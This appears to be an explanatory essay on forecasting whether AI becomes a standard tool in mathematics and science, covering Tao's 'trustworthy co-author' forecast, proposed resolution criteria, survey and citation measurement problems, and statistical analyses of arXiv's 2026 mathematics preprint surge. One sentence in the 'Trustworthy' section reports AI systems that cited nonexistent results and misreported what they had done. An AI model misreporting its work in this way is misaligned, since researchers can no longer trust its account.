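# Will AI become a standard research tool in mathematics and the sciences? How to forecast it and which indicators would show it

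## The question and the background it needs

Researchers in mathematics and the natural sciences use artificial intelligence (AI) to search the literature, write code, polish text and look for proofs. It is not yet clear whether AI will become a standard tool in these fields, meaning one that most active researchers use repeatedly for central tasks and rely on without treating its use as remarkable. Forecasts go back at least to 12 June 2023, when the mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *Embracing change and resetting expectations* that he expected "2026-level AI, when used properly" to be "a trustworthy co-author" in mathematical research and many other fields. Tao is a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a winner of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

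Tao had been trying out GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to write replies to requests. Given the first pages of a recent paper, GPT-4 could produce half a dozen questions that an expert might ask at a talk. Its mathematics read like an expert's but was often nonsense, and the errors showed only on a line-by-line reading. He therefore based his forecast on the model working together with internet search, symbolic algebra software, and proof verifiers, which are programs that check every step of a proof.

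### Why the forecast is hard to mark

The date has arrived, but nobody can simply judge the forecast right or wrong, because most of its terms allow more than one reading. Within weeks, Jim Fan (2023), an AI researcher at the chip company Nvidia, had also changed it in retelling. On 28 June 2023 he reported that Tao expected a trustworthy co-author by 2026, keeping the condition about search and symbolic tools but leaving out "when used properly". Those words let a defender of the forecast blame any failure on the user, so without them every false proof counts against it.

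"Co-author" can be meant literally or loosely. The Leiden Declaration, a set of recommendations from June 2026 backed by the International Mathematical Union, says that credit and responsibility for a result belong to humans. Tao (2026) endorses it in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on his lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians. Under this convention, the forecast fails if "co-author" is meant literally, however good the systems are. In the loose sense, a co-author is a colleague who contributes ideas and whose work the others can rely on, so the dispute is about how much the AI must contribute and how often it may be wrong.

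"Trustworthy" is harder to define. It could mean that a mathematician can use an answer without checking it, but few would have said the systems of early 2026 met that standard. In February Tao told *The Atlantic* that an AI usually gives no good indication of how confident it is (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Overconfident AI*, 2026). In Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, the vice president for publications of the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics describes systems that cited nonexistent results and misreported what they had done.

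It could also mean that an answer holds up once a verifier has passed it. For example, in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked with Claude, Anthropic's AI system. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step of an argument. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof within a day. Trust in the proof rests on the checking programs, regardless of who or what wrote it. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a preprint (a paper made public before peer review), describes trust across mathematics as moving from the referee to Lean.

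Yet the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human fully understands the proof so far, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Tao had proposed in August that authors should not publish a result, even one a computer has verified, unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it.

The phrase "2026-level AI" covers systems that differed a good deal over the year. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, gives the example of the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin. In an interview that appeared in December 2025, he said AI helped mostly with writing and transcribing text, but by August 2026 he found the best models better than himself at some tasks.

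Tao offers a template for claims about AI's research abilities: at some point soon, some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, manage some research-level tasks in some fields, with some rate of success and some level of quality. The claim changes depending on how each "some" is filled in. Public evidence is not enough to tell which version is correct, because people announce successes and not failures, and often do not disclose the number of attempts, the computing cost or the amount of human help.

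Tao's own remarks during 2026 are also mixed. At a conference in March he called current models "ready for primetime" in mathematics and theoretical physics, since AI now "saves more time than it wastes". This account comes from OpenAI's *Terence Tao* (2026). OpenAI is an interested party, but the account includes his reservation that the models are useful assistants, not peers. AI Beat, an anonymous blog, assessed the forecast the same month and found AI trustworthy for narrow tasks whose output a person can check immediately. It added that the forecast's grade depends on how one interpreted co-authorship.

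The tone had changed by September, when Tao (2026) published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration by 25 Fields medallists, including himself. They stated that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields of mathematics and that companies damage the subject by using such problems as a benchmark. In the autumn the journalist Elisabeth Bumiller reported in *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'* that Tao was doing very little mathematics. The March remark was about saving time and the September declaration was about solving problems, and neither ability is quite what is expected of a co-author.

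### Two kinds of AI in research

Tao's forecast was about general-purpose AI, meaning language models and the assistants built on them. Scientists also use machine-learning models trained for a single scientific task. The best-known example is AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind trained to predict a protein's shape from its sequence.

Work on the equations of fluid flow shows the contrast between single-task models and general-purpose agents. Anima Anandkumar of Caltech and her team used a physics-informed neural network, a single-task model that combines data with the laws of physics, on the Euler equations, a simplified form of the Navier–Stokes equations. In September 2026, OpenAI ran thousands of agents for four days on the Navier–Stokes equations themselves. An agent is a general-purpose AI system that carries out a multi-step task, such as running code and drafting a paper, with little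 supervision. In The Straits Times' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Antieau points out that OpenAI's agents followed a programme that others had developed over many years. Anandkumar's model did not build on earlier work in that way, although people still had to design it.

The more important difference for forecasting routine use is how much skill each kind of AI requires. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, Geordie Williamson, a mathematician at the University of Sydney, recalls that older machine-learning work took serious engineering and was close to impossible for a mathematician with no background in training neural networks. With a language model, he can run an experiment in 20 minutes that would have taken two weeks, though most of these experiments fail. General-purpose AI can therefore spread through a department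 without anyone learning to train a model. It became even more useful in late 2025, when agents grew reliable enough for research work.

Some systems do not fit neatly on either side. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has a general-purpose language model write computer programs, then varies and selects them over many rounds to find better solutions. Tao and three colleagues tried it on 67 mathematical problems. It improved slightly on the best known result in 23, matched it in 36 and fell short in eight.

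### What researchers use general-purpose AI for

Literature search is among the most common uses of AI that mathematicians describe, as is drafting, translating, transcribing and correcting text. Igor Pak of UCLA told Quanta Magazine that ChatGPT finds references and connections that Google Scholar misses, because Google Scholar does not search by meaning. Tao writes in his August essay that he used AI to search the literature, generate diagrams, complete text and turn his lecture slides into a paper. He also uses it to write code, make plots, run long but routine calculations, and test whether an approach is worth pursuing before he spends hours on it.

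Proof is more demanding for both the system and the user. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, then at UCLA, used ChatGPT to try to settle whether an optimisation method that Yurii Nesterov published in 1983 always converges to the best value. ChatGPT kept giving him wrong proofs, but the steps before the error were sometimes correct and useful. Ryu checked each answer and included the sound parts in his next request. He proved a simplified version after about 12 hours of work over three days, and the full result a few days later. He thought a top optimisation journal would have accepted it on its merits. A few months after sharing the paper he went to work for OpenAI, which is relevant when weighing his enthusiasm.

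Formal verification means translating a proof into a language such as Lean so that a computer can check it. This was slow, specialised work until 2026. *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* (2026), a blog article, relays Tao's post of 21 June about a UCLA project that translates numerical estimates from number theory into Lean. Volunteers who knew both the number theory and Lean had needed weeks to claim and finish a task, but AI was now finishing almost every task within hours.

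These uses require very different degrees of trust. An error in AI's corrections to an author's English may leave an awkward sentence, but an error in a lemma it supplies can invalidate the proof of a theorem. Authors in both cases can truthfully report that they used AI, so the number of users is a poor measure of how much AI is used in the research itself.

### How a paper reaches arXiv

Much of the evidence on mathematics comes from arXiv, the main server for preprints in mathematics, physics and computer science. The physicist Paul Ginsparg started it in 1991. An author uploads a paper, chooses a primary category and may suggest others. Someone new to a field usually needs an endorsement from an established author there. Volunteer moderators check that the submission is a genuine research paper in a suitable category, and can move, delay or reject it, but arXiv does not referee papers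 or check proofs. Accepted papers normally appear in the daily listing within a few days, with a permanent identifier. Authors can later post corrected versions, and the old ones stay public.

A typical record, that of Klowden and Tao's *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026), lists the paper's category (math.HO, for history and overview), date and time of submission (27 March 2026), and version number (v1). It also includes a note that the authors wrote the essay for a reference book on the philosophy of mathematics. Mathematics has about thirty categories, including number theory (math.NT) and combinatorics (math.CO).

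Authors can also cross-list a paper under categories other than its primary one. A number theorist who verifies a theorem in Lean might choose math.NT as the primary category and cross-list the paper to the computer science category for logic. The paper has one identifier but appears in both listings, so adding up the category totals counts some papers several times. A count by primary category includes each paper once. Including cross-listings in a count of mathematics papers also brings in work whose primary category is in physics or computer science.

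Mathematicians post almost all their papers on arXiv. A mathematical paper contains its whole argument, so readers can judge it without a laboratory. Posting early also establishes the date of a discovery, since journals often take a year or more to referee a paper, and they generally accept papers that are already public. In laboratory fields, results rest on data, materials and equipment that a paper only describes. Researchers may also fear that a rival will overtake them, or may want to file a patent first. Biologists, chemists and medical researchers have their own servers, such as bioRxiv, ChemRxiv and medRxiv, but posting is less common in those fields. New preprints are therefore a fairly good record of mathematical research, but a patchy record of much experimental science.

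### Capability, adoption and routine use

Discussions of AI in research often fail to distinguish between what AI can do, how many researchers use it, and whether they use it routinely. Tao's forecast is about what a system can achieve with a skilled user, so it could come true even if most mathematicians never used such a system.

The most dramatic evidence is about capability. First Proof, an independent project, collects research problems whose solutions have never been online and has experts referee the answers. In its second batch, four AI systems running on models available to the public in May 2026 attempted ten problems. For seven of them, at least one system's answer passed. Tao puts the computing cost at tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. *Calabi-Yau at 50* reports that on 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems.

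Adoption is the share of researchers who use AI at all, and it depends on price, access and attitudes as well as capability. OpenAI's October papers came from an internal model, and Alpöge also had an internal version of Claude. In The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, the computer scientist Vaishnavi Sundararajan doubts whether ordinary academics will get systems comparable to those on which companies spend millions. Above all, Tao wants to avoid authors hiding their use of AI for fear of criticism, which would make adoption look lower than it is.

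Routine use is a stronger condition than adoption. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University estimates that he spends about two-thirds of his time using AI. Johannes Schmitt of ETH Zurich describes colleagues who tried a model, found that most of what it told them was slightly wrong, and stopped using it. A survey of whether people had ever used AI would count them all as users. The better tool also does not always become the standard one. In the interview *Terence Tao*, Tao told Dwarkesh Patel that nothing is special about the number ten, and that people use base ten because everyone else does and have built their computers and notation around it. The same inertia could hold back a capable AI system, or keep a mediocre one in place once students, journals and software depend on it.

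Six kinds of indicator can help tell these things apart. Counts of new preprints, which rose sharply in mathematics in 2026, show a change in output but not its cause. Authors' statements about AI show what they used it for, if they declare it. Statistical traces in the text of papers can reveal undeclared use, with some error. Surveys and the usage records of AI companies come closest to measuring how often people use the tools. Publications that use AI as a research method cover the natural sciences, where preprints are a less reliable guide. Checks on the correctness of AI-assisted work help show whether researchers who try AI will have good reason to keep relying on it.

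## Wording the forecast so that it can be settled

Two people could agree on every fact about how mathematicians use AI and still disagree about whether it has become a standard tool. Tao's forecast of a trustworthy co-author has the same weakness. Forecasters avoid this problem by stating in advance a rule, called a resolution criterion, for judging each forecast true or false. There is no generally accepted rule for when a research tool counts as standard, so the conditions and thresholds below are a proposal, and others could reasonably set them higher or lower.

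### Five conditions for a standard tool

The definition of a standard tool has five conditions, listed in the table below. An active researcher can mean anyone who has made at least one paper public in the past two years.

| Condition | What to measure | Proposed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share | Active researchers who used AI in their research in the past year | More than half |
| Spread | The same share within each broad subfield | At least a quarter in every subfield |
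| Repetition | Active researchers who used AI in at least three of the past four weeks | More than half |
| Central use | Papers in which AI contributed to the result, not only to the wording or the references | More than half |
| Unremarked reliance | Journals that handle AI-assisted papers under their ordinary rules; doctoral programmes that teach students to do research with AI | More than half of each |

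Share and spread are easy to confuse. Duede, Dolan and colleagues (2024), in *Oil & Water?*, measured them separately in about 80 million papers from 20 fields. They called a paper AI-engaged if its abstract contained at least one term from a list that AI experts had checked, and nearly 9% of the papers from 2022 met this test. A few new journals could produce such a rise on their own, so they also measured how evenly the AI-engaged papers were distributed across journals. For this they used the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality. If x₁ to xₙ are the percentages for a field's n journals in ascending order, the coefficient is

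G = [(1 − n)x₁ + (3 − n)x₂ + … + (n − 1)xₙ] / [n(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)]

and they define ubiquity as 1 − G. Suppose a field has four journals, each with 10% AI-engaged papers. Then G is 0 and ubiquity is 1. If one journal has 40% and the other three have none, the average is still 10%, but G is 0.75 and ubiquity falls to 0.25.

Ubiquity can mislead on its own, because four journals with a 1% share each also get the maximum score of 1. The wording proposed in the table therefore sets a minimum share in every subfield, which is also easier to check. Journals are also an imperfect stand-in for people, since one research group can publish in many of them.

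The four-week window for repetition excludes people like Schmitt's colleagues, who tried a model and gave it up, but allows for a week of travel or examinations. Central use has to be defined differently in different fields. In mathematics it covers formulating a problem, finding a proof and verifying one formally, while in an experimental science it covers designing an experiment and producing or analysing the data behind a main finding.

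The hardest condition to measure is whether researchers rely on AI without remarking on it, and journal rules and teaching capture only part of this. Another sign would be authors no longer advertising AI in titles and abstracts, but that sign is ambiguous, as the history of older software shows.

### How earlier tools met some conditions and not others

Computer algebra systems, such as Maple, manipulate formulas symbolically. Jarvis, Buteau and Lavicza surveyed mathematicians at Canadian universities and colleges in *Computer Algebra System (CAS) Usage and Sustainability in University Mathematics Instruction* (2009). Of the 302 who answered, 81% used computer algebra in their research and 69% in their teaching. Taken at face value, these figures put computer algebra far above the proposed threshold for share.

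However, Canada had an estimated 2,300 such mathematicians, and those who used the software were probably more willing to answer a questionnaire about it. Without any assumptions about the people who did not reply, the true share using it for research could be anywhere from 11% to 98%. It is unlikely to be near either end, but a resolution criterion that relies on a survey should specify how the forecast will be settled if most people do not answer.

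In *Friend or Foe?*, published the same year, Bunt, Terry and Lank (2009) studied how nine mathematicians worked. They had expected computational tools to matter a good deal but found that these played "only a minor role". The mathematicians needed to see how the software had reached an answer. They also found its typed exchanges rigid, wanted to write and draw in two dimensions, and did much of their early thinking with colleagues. This small study is compatible with the national survey, where someone who checks an integral once a month is a user even though the software has little part in their research. Language models have made typed exchanges much less rigid, but mathematicians still need to see why an answer is true.

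Teaching lagged behind research in adopting computer algebra. Only 22% of the Canadian users allowed it in final examinations. When Jarvis and colleagues reviewed published accounts of teaching with the software, 67% concerned a single course and 6% a whole degree programme. Marshall, Buteau and colleagues (2012), in *Do mathematicians integrate computer algebra systems in university teaching?*, quote one interviewee as saying "If it is not in the exam it is not on the course", and a lecturer who held that traditional examinations were the true test of whether classroom technology had worked. The best predictor of whether mathematicians taught with computer algebra was whether they used it in their own research. Use in teaching is therefore likely to be a late indicator for AI as well, and it may stay low for reasons that have little to do with how useful the tool is.

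Whether a tool counts as standard can depend heavily on the field chosen, as with LaTeX, the typesetting system in which mathematicians write their papers. TeX, on which LaTeX is built, was almost universal in high-energy physics by 1990, according to *Physicists Thriving with Paperless Publishing*. The writing platform Authorea reports that LaTeX's share is 92% in mathematics and statistics, 60% in physics and astronomy and 45% in computer science, but estimates that authors used it for only 18% of all articles published in 2014.

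That last figure is rough, because Authorea took the shares from a 2009 article by Brischoux and Legagneux, applied them to 2014 output, and assumed no LaTeX use in other fields. Even a generous correction would leave LaTeX well short of a majority, so a forecast that it would become standard is right for mathematics but wrong for science as a whole.

LaTeX also meets every condition in mathematics except central use, because it helps mathematicians present a theorem but not prove one. AI could end up in the same position if nearly every mathematician used it to polish text and search the literature but few trusted it with an argument. Most people would probably call that a standard tool, but it is not what Tao forecast in 2023.

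### Why mentions fade when a tool succeeds

Statistical software, by contrast, is often central to a result yet missing from the paper. Howison and Bullard (2015), in *Software in the scientific literature*, examined a random sample of 90 biology articles and estimated that between 31% and 43% of software mentions involve a formal citation. The full study, reprinted as an appendix to Howison's grant proposal, *Improving the visibility of scholarly software work*, found 286 mentions of software across 59 of the 90 articles (65%). Of these mentions, 31% gave only the software's name in the text.

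The 65% includes only the software use that authors reported, so the true rate was almost certainly higher. Howison and Bullard also considered coding articles whose statistics or figures must have come from unnamed software, but decided this was too speculative to do reliably. Howison also describes interviews about three high-quality papers. The authors listed the software they had used, but very few of those packages appeared in the papers. One scientist guessed that less than 10% of software use leads to a citation.

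The sociologist Robert Merton used the name "obliteration by incorporation" for the more general pattern, in which an idea becomes so familiar that people stop citing its source. In *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023) measured this for 343 topics in physics. They used a topic model, a statistical program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to link each topic's catchphrases to the papers that founded it. They counted the papers that used a catchphrase without citing a founding paper, and found on average about one such hidden citation for every explicit one. The chance that a paper mentioning a topic also cited its source fell by about 20% over 20 years.

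The chance of citation was also lower for topics that physicists mentioned more often (a correlation of about −0.61), while the number of citations a topic already had made almost no difference. Some of that correlation may result from how the probability is calculated, since the number of mentions is its denominator. Part of the missing credit went to later work. In three of the four topics that Meng and colleagues examined closely, around 60% of the hidden citations were in papers that cited later work which itself cited the founding paper.

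For AI, the consequence is that a falling mention rate has two opposite explanations. Let u be the share of papers that used a tool and m the probability that the authors of such a paper mention it. The observed mention rate is then

r = u × m.

Suppose 30% of papers use AI and 80% of their authors say so, which gives a mention rate of 24%. A few years later the rate is 18%. Use may have dropped to 22.5% with authors as open as before, or it may have risen to 90% with only one author in five still thinking it worth mentioning. Counting mentions cannot distinguish these cases. The mention rate can also rise when use does not. A journal that makes a statement about AI compulsory will raise the rate by getting more authors to disclose their use, even if no more researchers use AI.

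Telling them apart takes separate evidence about u or m. One way to get it is to pick papers at random, ask their authors what they used, and compare the answers with what they wrote. Another is to look for a trace that does not depend on the author's choice. Hardly any author mentions LaTeX, but anyone can count LaTeX papers because arXiv asks for source files where they exist and distributes more than 90% of its papers with them. AI leaves a much fainter trace, in the wording of a text.

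The order in which references disappear may also help show whether AI is becoming standard or being abandoned. If AI follows the pattern in physics, citations of particular systems should become rare while their names are still common in the text, and the names should fade later. If researchers were abandoning AI, citations and names would probably fall together. The pattern in physics was seen in discoveries and may not hold for tools, and nobody has yet had time to check it for AI.

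### Choices in a resolution criterion

A forecast first needs to specify which papers it covers. Yu and Jin (2025), in *AI for Science*, found that AI-related articles made up 3.57% of all articles published in 2024 in the 145 journals of the Nature Index, a list of leading journals in the natural and health sciences. The share was 18.78% in one of those journals, *Nature Methods*. A question about "leading journals" that does not name them could therefore have answers that differ fivefold.

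The choice of denominator can matter even more. Suppose a field has 100 mathematicians. Twenty use AI on every paper and write five papers a year each, and the other 80 never use it and write one each. AI then contributes to 100 of 180 papers, or 56%, but only 20% of the mathematicians use it. If those 20 spend two-thirds of their working time with AI, as Gómez-Serrano estimates he does, it accounts for about 13% of the field's working hours. Only the share of papers passes a threshold of one half. Because AI may help its users write more papers, the share of papers that use it will tend to be higher than the share of people who do.

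Long author lists also raise the count of papers that involve AI. If each researcher has a 20% chance of using AI, independently of the others, a paper with one author has a 20% chance of involving it and a paper with five authors has a 67% chance. Paper counts would therefore make a laboratory science, where author lists are longer, look more advanced in its use of AI than mathematics, even if individual researchers in both fields used it at the same rate.

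A forecast's threshold has to fit its measure. Yu and Jin project that AI-related articles will level off at around 25% of Nature Index articles by 2050, and they regard that level as full integration. A forecast with a 50% threshold would therefore resolve "no" even if AI became as integrated as they expect. Nearly all researchers could be using AI even if only a quarter of papers were about AI methods.

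The forecast should specify the period in which papers first appear, though a journal article may describe work done two years earlier. Authors can add a statement about AI in a later arXiv version, so the criterion should also name the day on which readers download the papers.

A criterion should also name one release of its data source and disregard later revisions. A later release could fill gaps in the data and change the percentages even if people did research the same way. Duede and colleagues, for example, used the August 2023 release of a large public index of papers. They left out 2023 because the year was incomplete, and they left out law, sociology and geography because the index covered those fields unevenly from year to year.

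Their keyword test also counts a philosopher's critique of AI, and it misses a mathematician who used AI to prove a lemma and said so only in the acknowledgements. Human readers can tell such cases apart, but they take longer. The Software Sustainability Institute, a British organisation that supports research software, noted that automatic methods could not yet match people at finding software mentions. Howison describes an early program that found only 43% of the mentions present, although 94% of those it flagged were correct. Current language models probably do much better, but a question that relies on one should require its results to be checked against those of human readers.

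Finally, the source used to settle the question may stop publishing. It is better to name a replacement, and to cancel the question if the replacement fails too, than to let the answer default to "no". That default would mix a forecast about AI with a forecast about whether the source will survive. If the true chance of "yes" is 60% and there is an independent 20% chance that the source disappears, the correct forecast under that rule is 48%, and the 12-point difference comes entirely from the risk of losing the source.

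### Two specimen questions

The sample questions below measure the share of papers in which AI use is central. Measuring repeated use would require a separate question put directly to researchers.

For mathematics:

> Will general-purpose AI contribute to the central work of most new mathematics papers in 2029? The sample is 500 papers drawn at random from those that first appear on arXiv in 2029 with a primary category in mathematics. A paper counts if AI helped to formulate the problem, find any part of a proof, or verify a proof formally. Two mathematicians independently read the version current on 31 March 2030, and a third settles disagreements. If a paper does not mention such use, they ask the corresponding author and treat no reply within eight weeks as no use. The answer is "yes" if at least 272 papers count. If arXiv no longer takes mathematics papers, the sample comes from the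 server that receives the most. The question is cancelled if nobody has published a result by 31 December 2030.

For an experimental science:

> Will most biology articles published in 2030 report a main finding for which AI designed experiments or produced or analysed data? The sample is 500 of that year's research articles, drawn at random from the journals that the Web of Science index lists under its biology-related headings on 1 January 2030. If the index has closed, the sample comes from the last list of journals it published. An article counts if a language model, an agent or a machine-learning model trained for a single task did any of this work for a finding that the abstract reports. Two biologists independently read each article and its supplementary files, and a third settles disagreements. They write to the corresponding author on the same terms as in mathematics. The answer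 is "yes" if at least 272 articles count. The question is cancelled if nobody has published a result by 31 December 2031.

The biology question uses journals because preprints are an incomplete record of experimental work, and it includes single-task models because much of the AI in laboratories does only one task. It draws articles with equal probability. Howison and Bullard instead took 30 articles from the ten journals with the highest impact factors, 30 from the next hundred and 30 from the remaining 1,345. Their method guarantees that the sample includes influential journals, but ten journals supply a third of it. In their sample, 77% of articles in the top group and 57% in the lowest mentioned software, although with 30 articles in each group the difference could be chance.

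The figure of 272 follows from the sampling error. If a share p of the papers in a random sample of n is positive, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

If half of 500 papers are positive, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/500), or about 4.4 percentage points either way. A result of 260 papers, or 52%, would be compatible with a true share slightly below one half. At 272 papers, or 54.4%, the whole interval lies above 50%. Halving the margin would require reading four times as many papers.

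The sample can measure adoption in each subfield only roughly. Mathematics has about thirty arXiv categories, so each would contribute 17 papers on average, which by the same formula gives a margin of error of about 24 points. Five broad groups of 100 papers would reduce the margin to about 10 points, which is enough to spot a group that has hardly taken up AI.

The formula also assumes that readers draw each paper separately. If they chose 50 authors and read ten papers by each, they would learn less, because one person's papers resemble each other. With a correlation of 0.5 between two papers by the same author, the variance would be 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times as large and the margin about 10 points. Howison and Bullard acknowledge a similar problem in their intervals, which treat the 286 mentions as independent although they came from only 59 articles.

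Classification adds further error. In Howison and Bullard's first trial, two readers agreed on 68.2% of the software mentions in the articles that had any. After they wrote rules for the difficult cases, a newly trained reader reached 83.3% agreement. Deciding whether AI "helped to find" a proof is harder than spotting the name of a program, so a panel should publish its rules and worked examples before it reads the sample.

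Missing replies are the largest weakness of both specimens. Suppose 200 of the 500 mathematics papers state that AI contributed to the central work. The readers send queries about the other 300 and receive 150 replies, 60 of which report such a contribution. The count is then 260, or 52%, and the answer is "no". If AI use was as common among those who did not reply as among those who did, the true number is 320, or 64%. Counting missing replies as no use makes a "yes" hard to dispute but a "no" much weaker, so the panel should publish the number of replies with the verdict. Excluding the papers with no reply would not solve the problem, because people who are proud of using AI may be the most likely to answer.

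## What the growth of mathematics preprints shows

*Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?* (Contaldi, 2026) reports that arXiv received 8,203 mathematics papers in September 2026, against 3,945 in September 2025, not counting papers cross-listed under computer science. An AI agent retrieved the data, ran the statistics, drew the figures and wrote the first draft in about 3.75 hours and some 60 exchanges with Carlo Contaldi, a physicist at Imperial College London. Contaldi, who thinks the work would otherwise have taken him at least a week, reviewed the analysis and takes responsibility for it. The paper is a preprint from late October 2026, but anyone can repeat the counts from arXiv's public records.

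A doubling of mathematics preprints within a year could mean that mathematicians have taken up AI, but it could also come from a counting error, growth that would have happened anyway, or a few people posting a great deal.

### Dating each paper correctly

arXiv's official series, *Monthly Submissions* (2026), gives the number of new submissions each month since August 1991. It counts each paper once, in the month it first arrived.

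Searching arXiv by the date of each paper's latest version can overstate growth. In February 2026, *Looks Like it is Happening…* (Woit, 2026) reported that submissions in theoretical high-energy physics (arXiv's hep-th category) had nearly doubled. Peter Woit, of Columbia University's mathematics department, is a critic of research in that field. His search found 1,192 papers for December 2025 against 780 for December 2024, a rise of 53%. A reader, Jerry Ling, pointed out that the search had used latest-version dates. By date of first submission, there were 855 papers in December 2025 and 815 a year earlier, a rise of 5%. The same correction reduced the January rise from 73% to 13%.

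A search by latest version counts each paper in the month of its last revision. Recent months therefore include older papers with new revisions, and earlier months lose papers that were revised later. This made Woit's first count too high for December 2025 and too low for December 2022, when it gave 634 papers instead of 800.

Fowlie (2026) showed with a short simulation that dating papers by their latest revision is enough to create an apparent surge. He assumed that authors submit about 250 papers every month for five years and revise each one about six months later, when a journal publishes it. A month in the distant past then holds about 250 papers, while the current month holds nearly 250 unrevised papers plus about 250 revised ones. Submissions therefore seem to have doubled, although the rate never changed. An AI-generated analysis of the arXiv data had treated the same surge in revisions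 as real and suggested that authors' use of AI caused it.

### Mathematics against its own trend

A correct count still needs a baseline, because arXiv has grown by about 9% a year for three decades. Contaldi models the number of papers N in a month t, measured in years, as

ln N(t) = a + b·t + sₘ + w·ln(W/21.75) + Σ cⱼ·max(0, t − τⱼ) + error.

The logarithm turns constant percentage growth into a straight line with slope b. sₘ is a fixed adjustment for each calendar month, since some months are always busier than others. W is the number of weekdays in the month, which averages 21.75. Each cⱼ is a change in slope, called a break, at date τⱼ.

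To compare fields, Contaldi fits the model without breaks to the monthly counts from January 2022 to November 2025 and extends the line. The excess is the average gap between the actual counts and this line from December 2025 to September 2026. For mathematics, the line rises by 7.3% a year and the excess is 26.5%.

Before December 2025, the monthly counts scattered around the line by about 4%, which puts the excess at 21 standard errors. That figure is too high, because the calculation treats the months as independent and the line as exactly known. If successive months in mathematics were as correlated as they are in arXiv's total (0.21), ten months would carry about as much information as six or seven independent ones. The excess would then be about 17 standard errors, which is still too large to plausibly be due to chance.

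Growth also accelerated sharply, which the average doesn't show. Year-over-year growth in the monthly count was near 15% until February 2026, then reached 32% in May, 46% in June and July, 79% in August and 108% in September. If mathematics had kept growing by 7.3% a year, September's count would have been about 4,230. The actual count was nearly double that.

To date the change, Contaldi adds one break to the model, tries it in every month from January 2023 to June 2026, and keeps the date that fits best. Since an extra break can only improve the fit, he scores each version by the Bayesian information criterion,

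BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + p ln n,

where n is the number of months, RSS is the sum of the squared errors and p is the number of parameters. A lower score is better, and with 57 months each extra parameter adds about 4 points. For mathematics the best date is March 2026. A break there lowers the score by 123 points, which means that it removes about nine-tenths of the squared error. April 2026 is the only other month that does nearly as well.

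The same search on the whole of arXiv finds two breaks since the pandemic. The first falls in mid-2022, before ChatGPT's release that November, and comes from the growth of computer science. The number of papers without a computer science listing kept growing by about 8% a year until late 2025, with no visible effect from three years of chatbots. The second break falls between December 2025 and February 2026, shortly after AI companies released models that could work on their own for long stretches. Contaldi concludes that output responded to tools that could carry a project through many steps, and not to chatbots.

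His best single break comes before the new agents in astrophysics (September 2024), economics (December 2024), general relativity (March 2025) and statistics (May 2025). A gradual rise has no true break date, so the search may place one almost anywhere along it. Even so, the agents explain the sharp break in mathematics better than they explain the slower changes elsewhere.

### Mathematics against other fields

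*The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, preprint, 3 September 2026) compares mathematics with other fields instead of with its own past. It uses a synthetic control, a weighted average of other archives built to match mathematics before the period in question. The same average, continued into 2026, estimates what would have happened in mathematics without the change being studied.

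The method starts from the logarithm of each archive's monthly count, adjusted for the season. Call this Y_M for mathematics and Y_j for each of 18 other archives. Nee and colleagues choose weights w_j that are never negative and add up to 1, so as to minimise

average over 2018–2025 of (Y_M − Σ w_j Y_j)² + λ Σ w_j².

The first part measures how badly the imitation fits. The second penalises concentrating the weight on a few archives. Its strength, λ, is 0.01, the value that gave the best predictions for held-out years. Astrophysics gets the largest weight, 12.8%, followed by condensed matter physics with 11.4% and theoretical high-energy physics with 10.0%. Computer science gets 2.0%. Mathematical physics is excluded because many of its papers also appear in the mathematics listing.

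The counterfactual stays within 2% of the real annual totals from 2022 to 2025. For January to August 2026, it predicts 42,113 papers in the mathematics listing. The listing had 47,127, which is 33.5% more than in the same months of 2025 but only 11.9% more than predicted.

To test how unusual a gap of 11.9% is, Nee and colleagues built a synthetic control for every other archive in the same way and calculated the ratio of each archive's errors in 2026 to its earlier errors. Mathematics had the largest ratio among the 15 archives with an adequate fit. The probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 15, or 6.7%, the lowest this test can give with 15 archives.

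They also reran the method as if the surge had begun in an earlier year. This gave gaps of 1.1% for 2023, 1.9% for 2024 and −6.6% for 2025. The method was therefore off by 6.6% in a year with no known surge, more than half of the gap it found for 2026. Excluding designs that fitted poorly before 2026, the estimate ranges from 9.6% to 14.9% depending on the comparison archives and the starting year. With six archives outside physics, the poorly fitting designs gave gaps from −3.4% to 11.3%.

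### Why the estimates differ

The two preprints contain at least five figures for the growth of mathematics, all for 2026 or nearly so.

| Source | Comparison | Months | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaldi | Same months a year earlier | January–September | 43.6% |
| Nee and colleagues | Same months a year earlier | January–August | 33.5% |
| Nee and colleagues | Mathematics' own trend, 2018 to November 2022 | January–August | 36.8% |
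| Contaldi | Mathematics' own trend, 2022 to November 2025 | December–September | 26.5% |
| Nee and colleagues | Weighted average of other archives | January–August | 11.9% |

September accounts for nearly all of the difference between the first two rows. Mathematics gained 13,726 papers in Contaldi's count, 4,258 of them in September. Without September, his growth rate is about 34%, almost the same as Nee and colleagues' rate.

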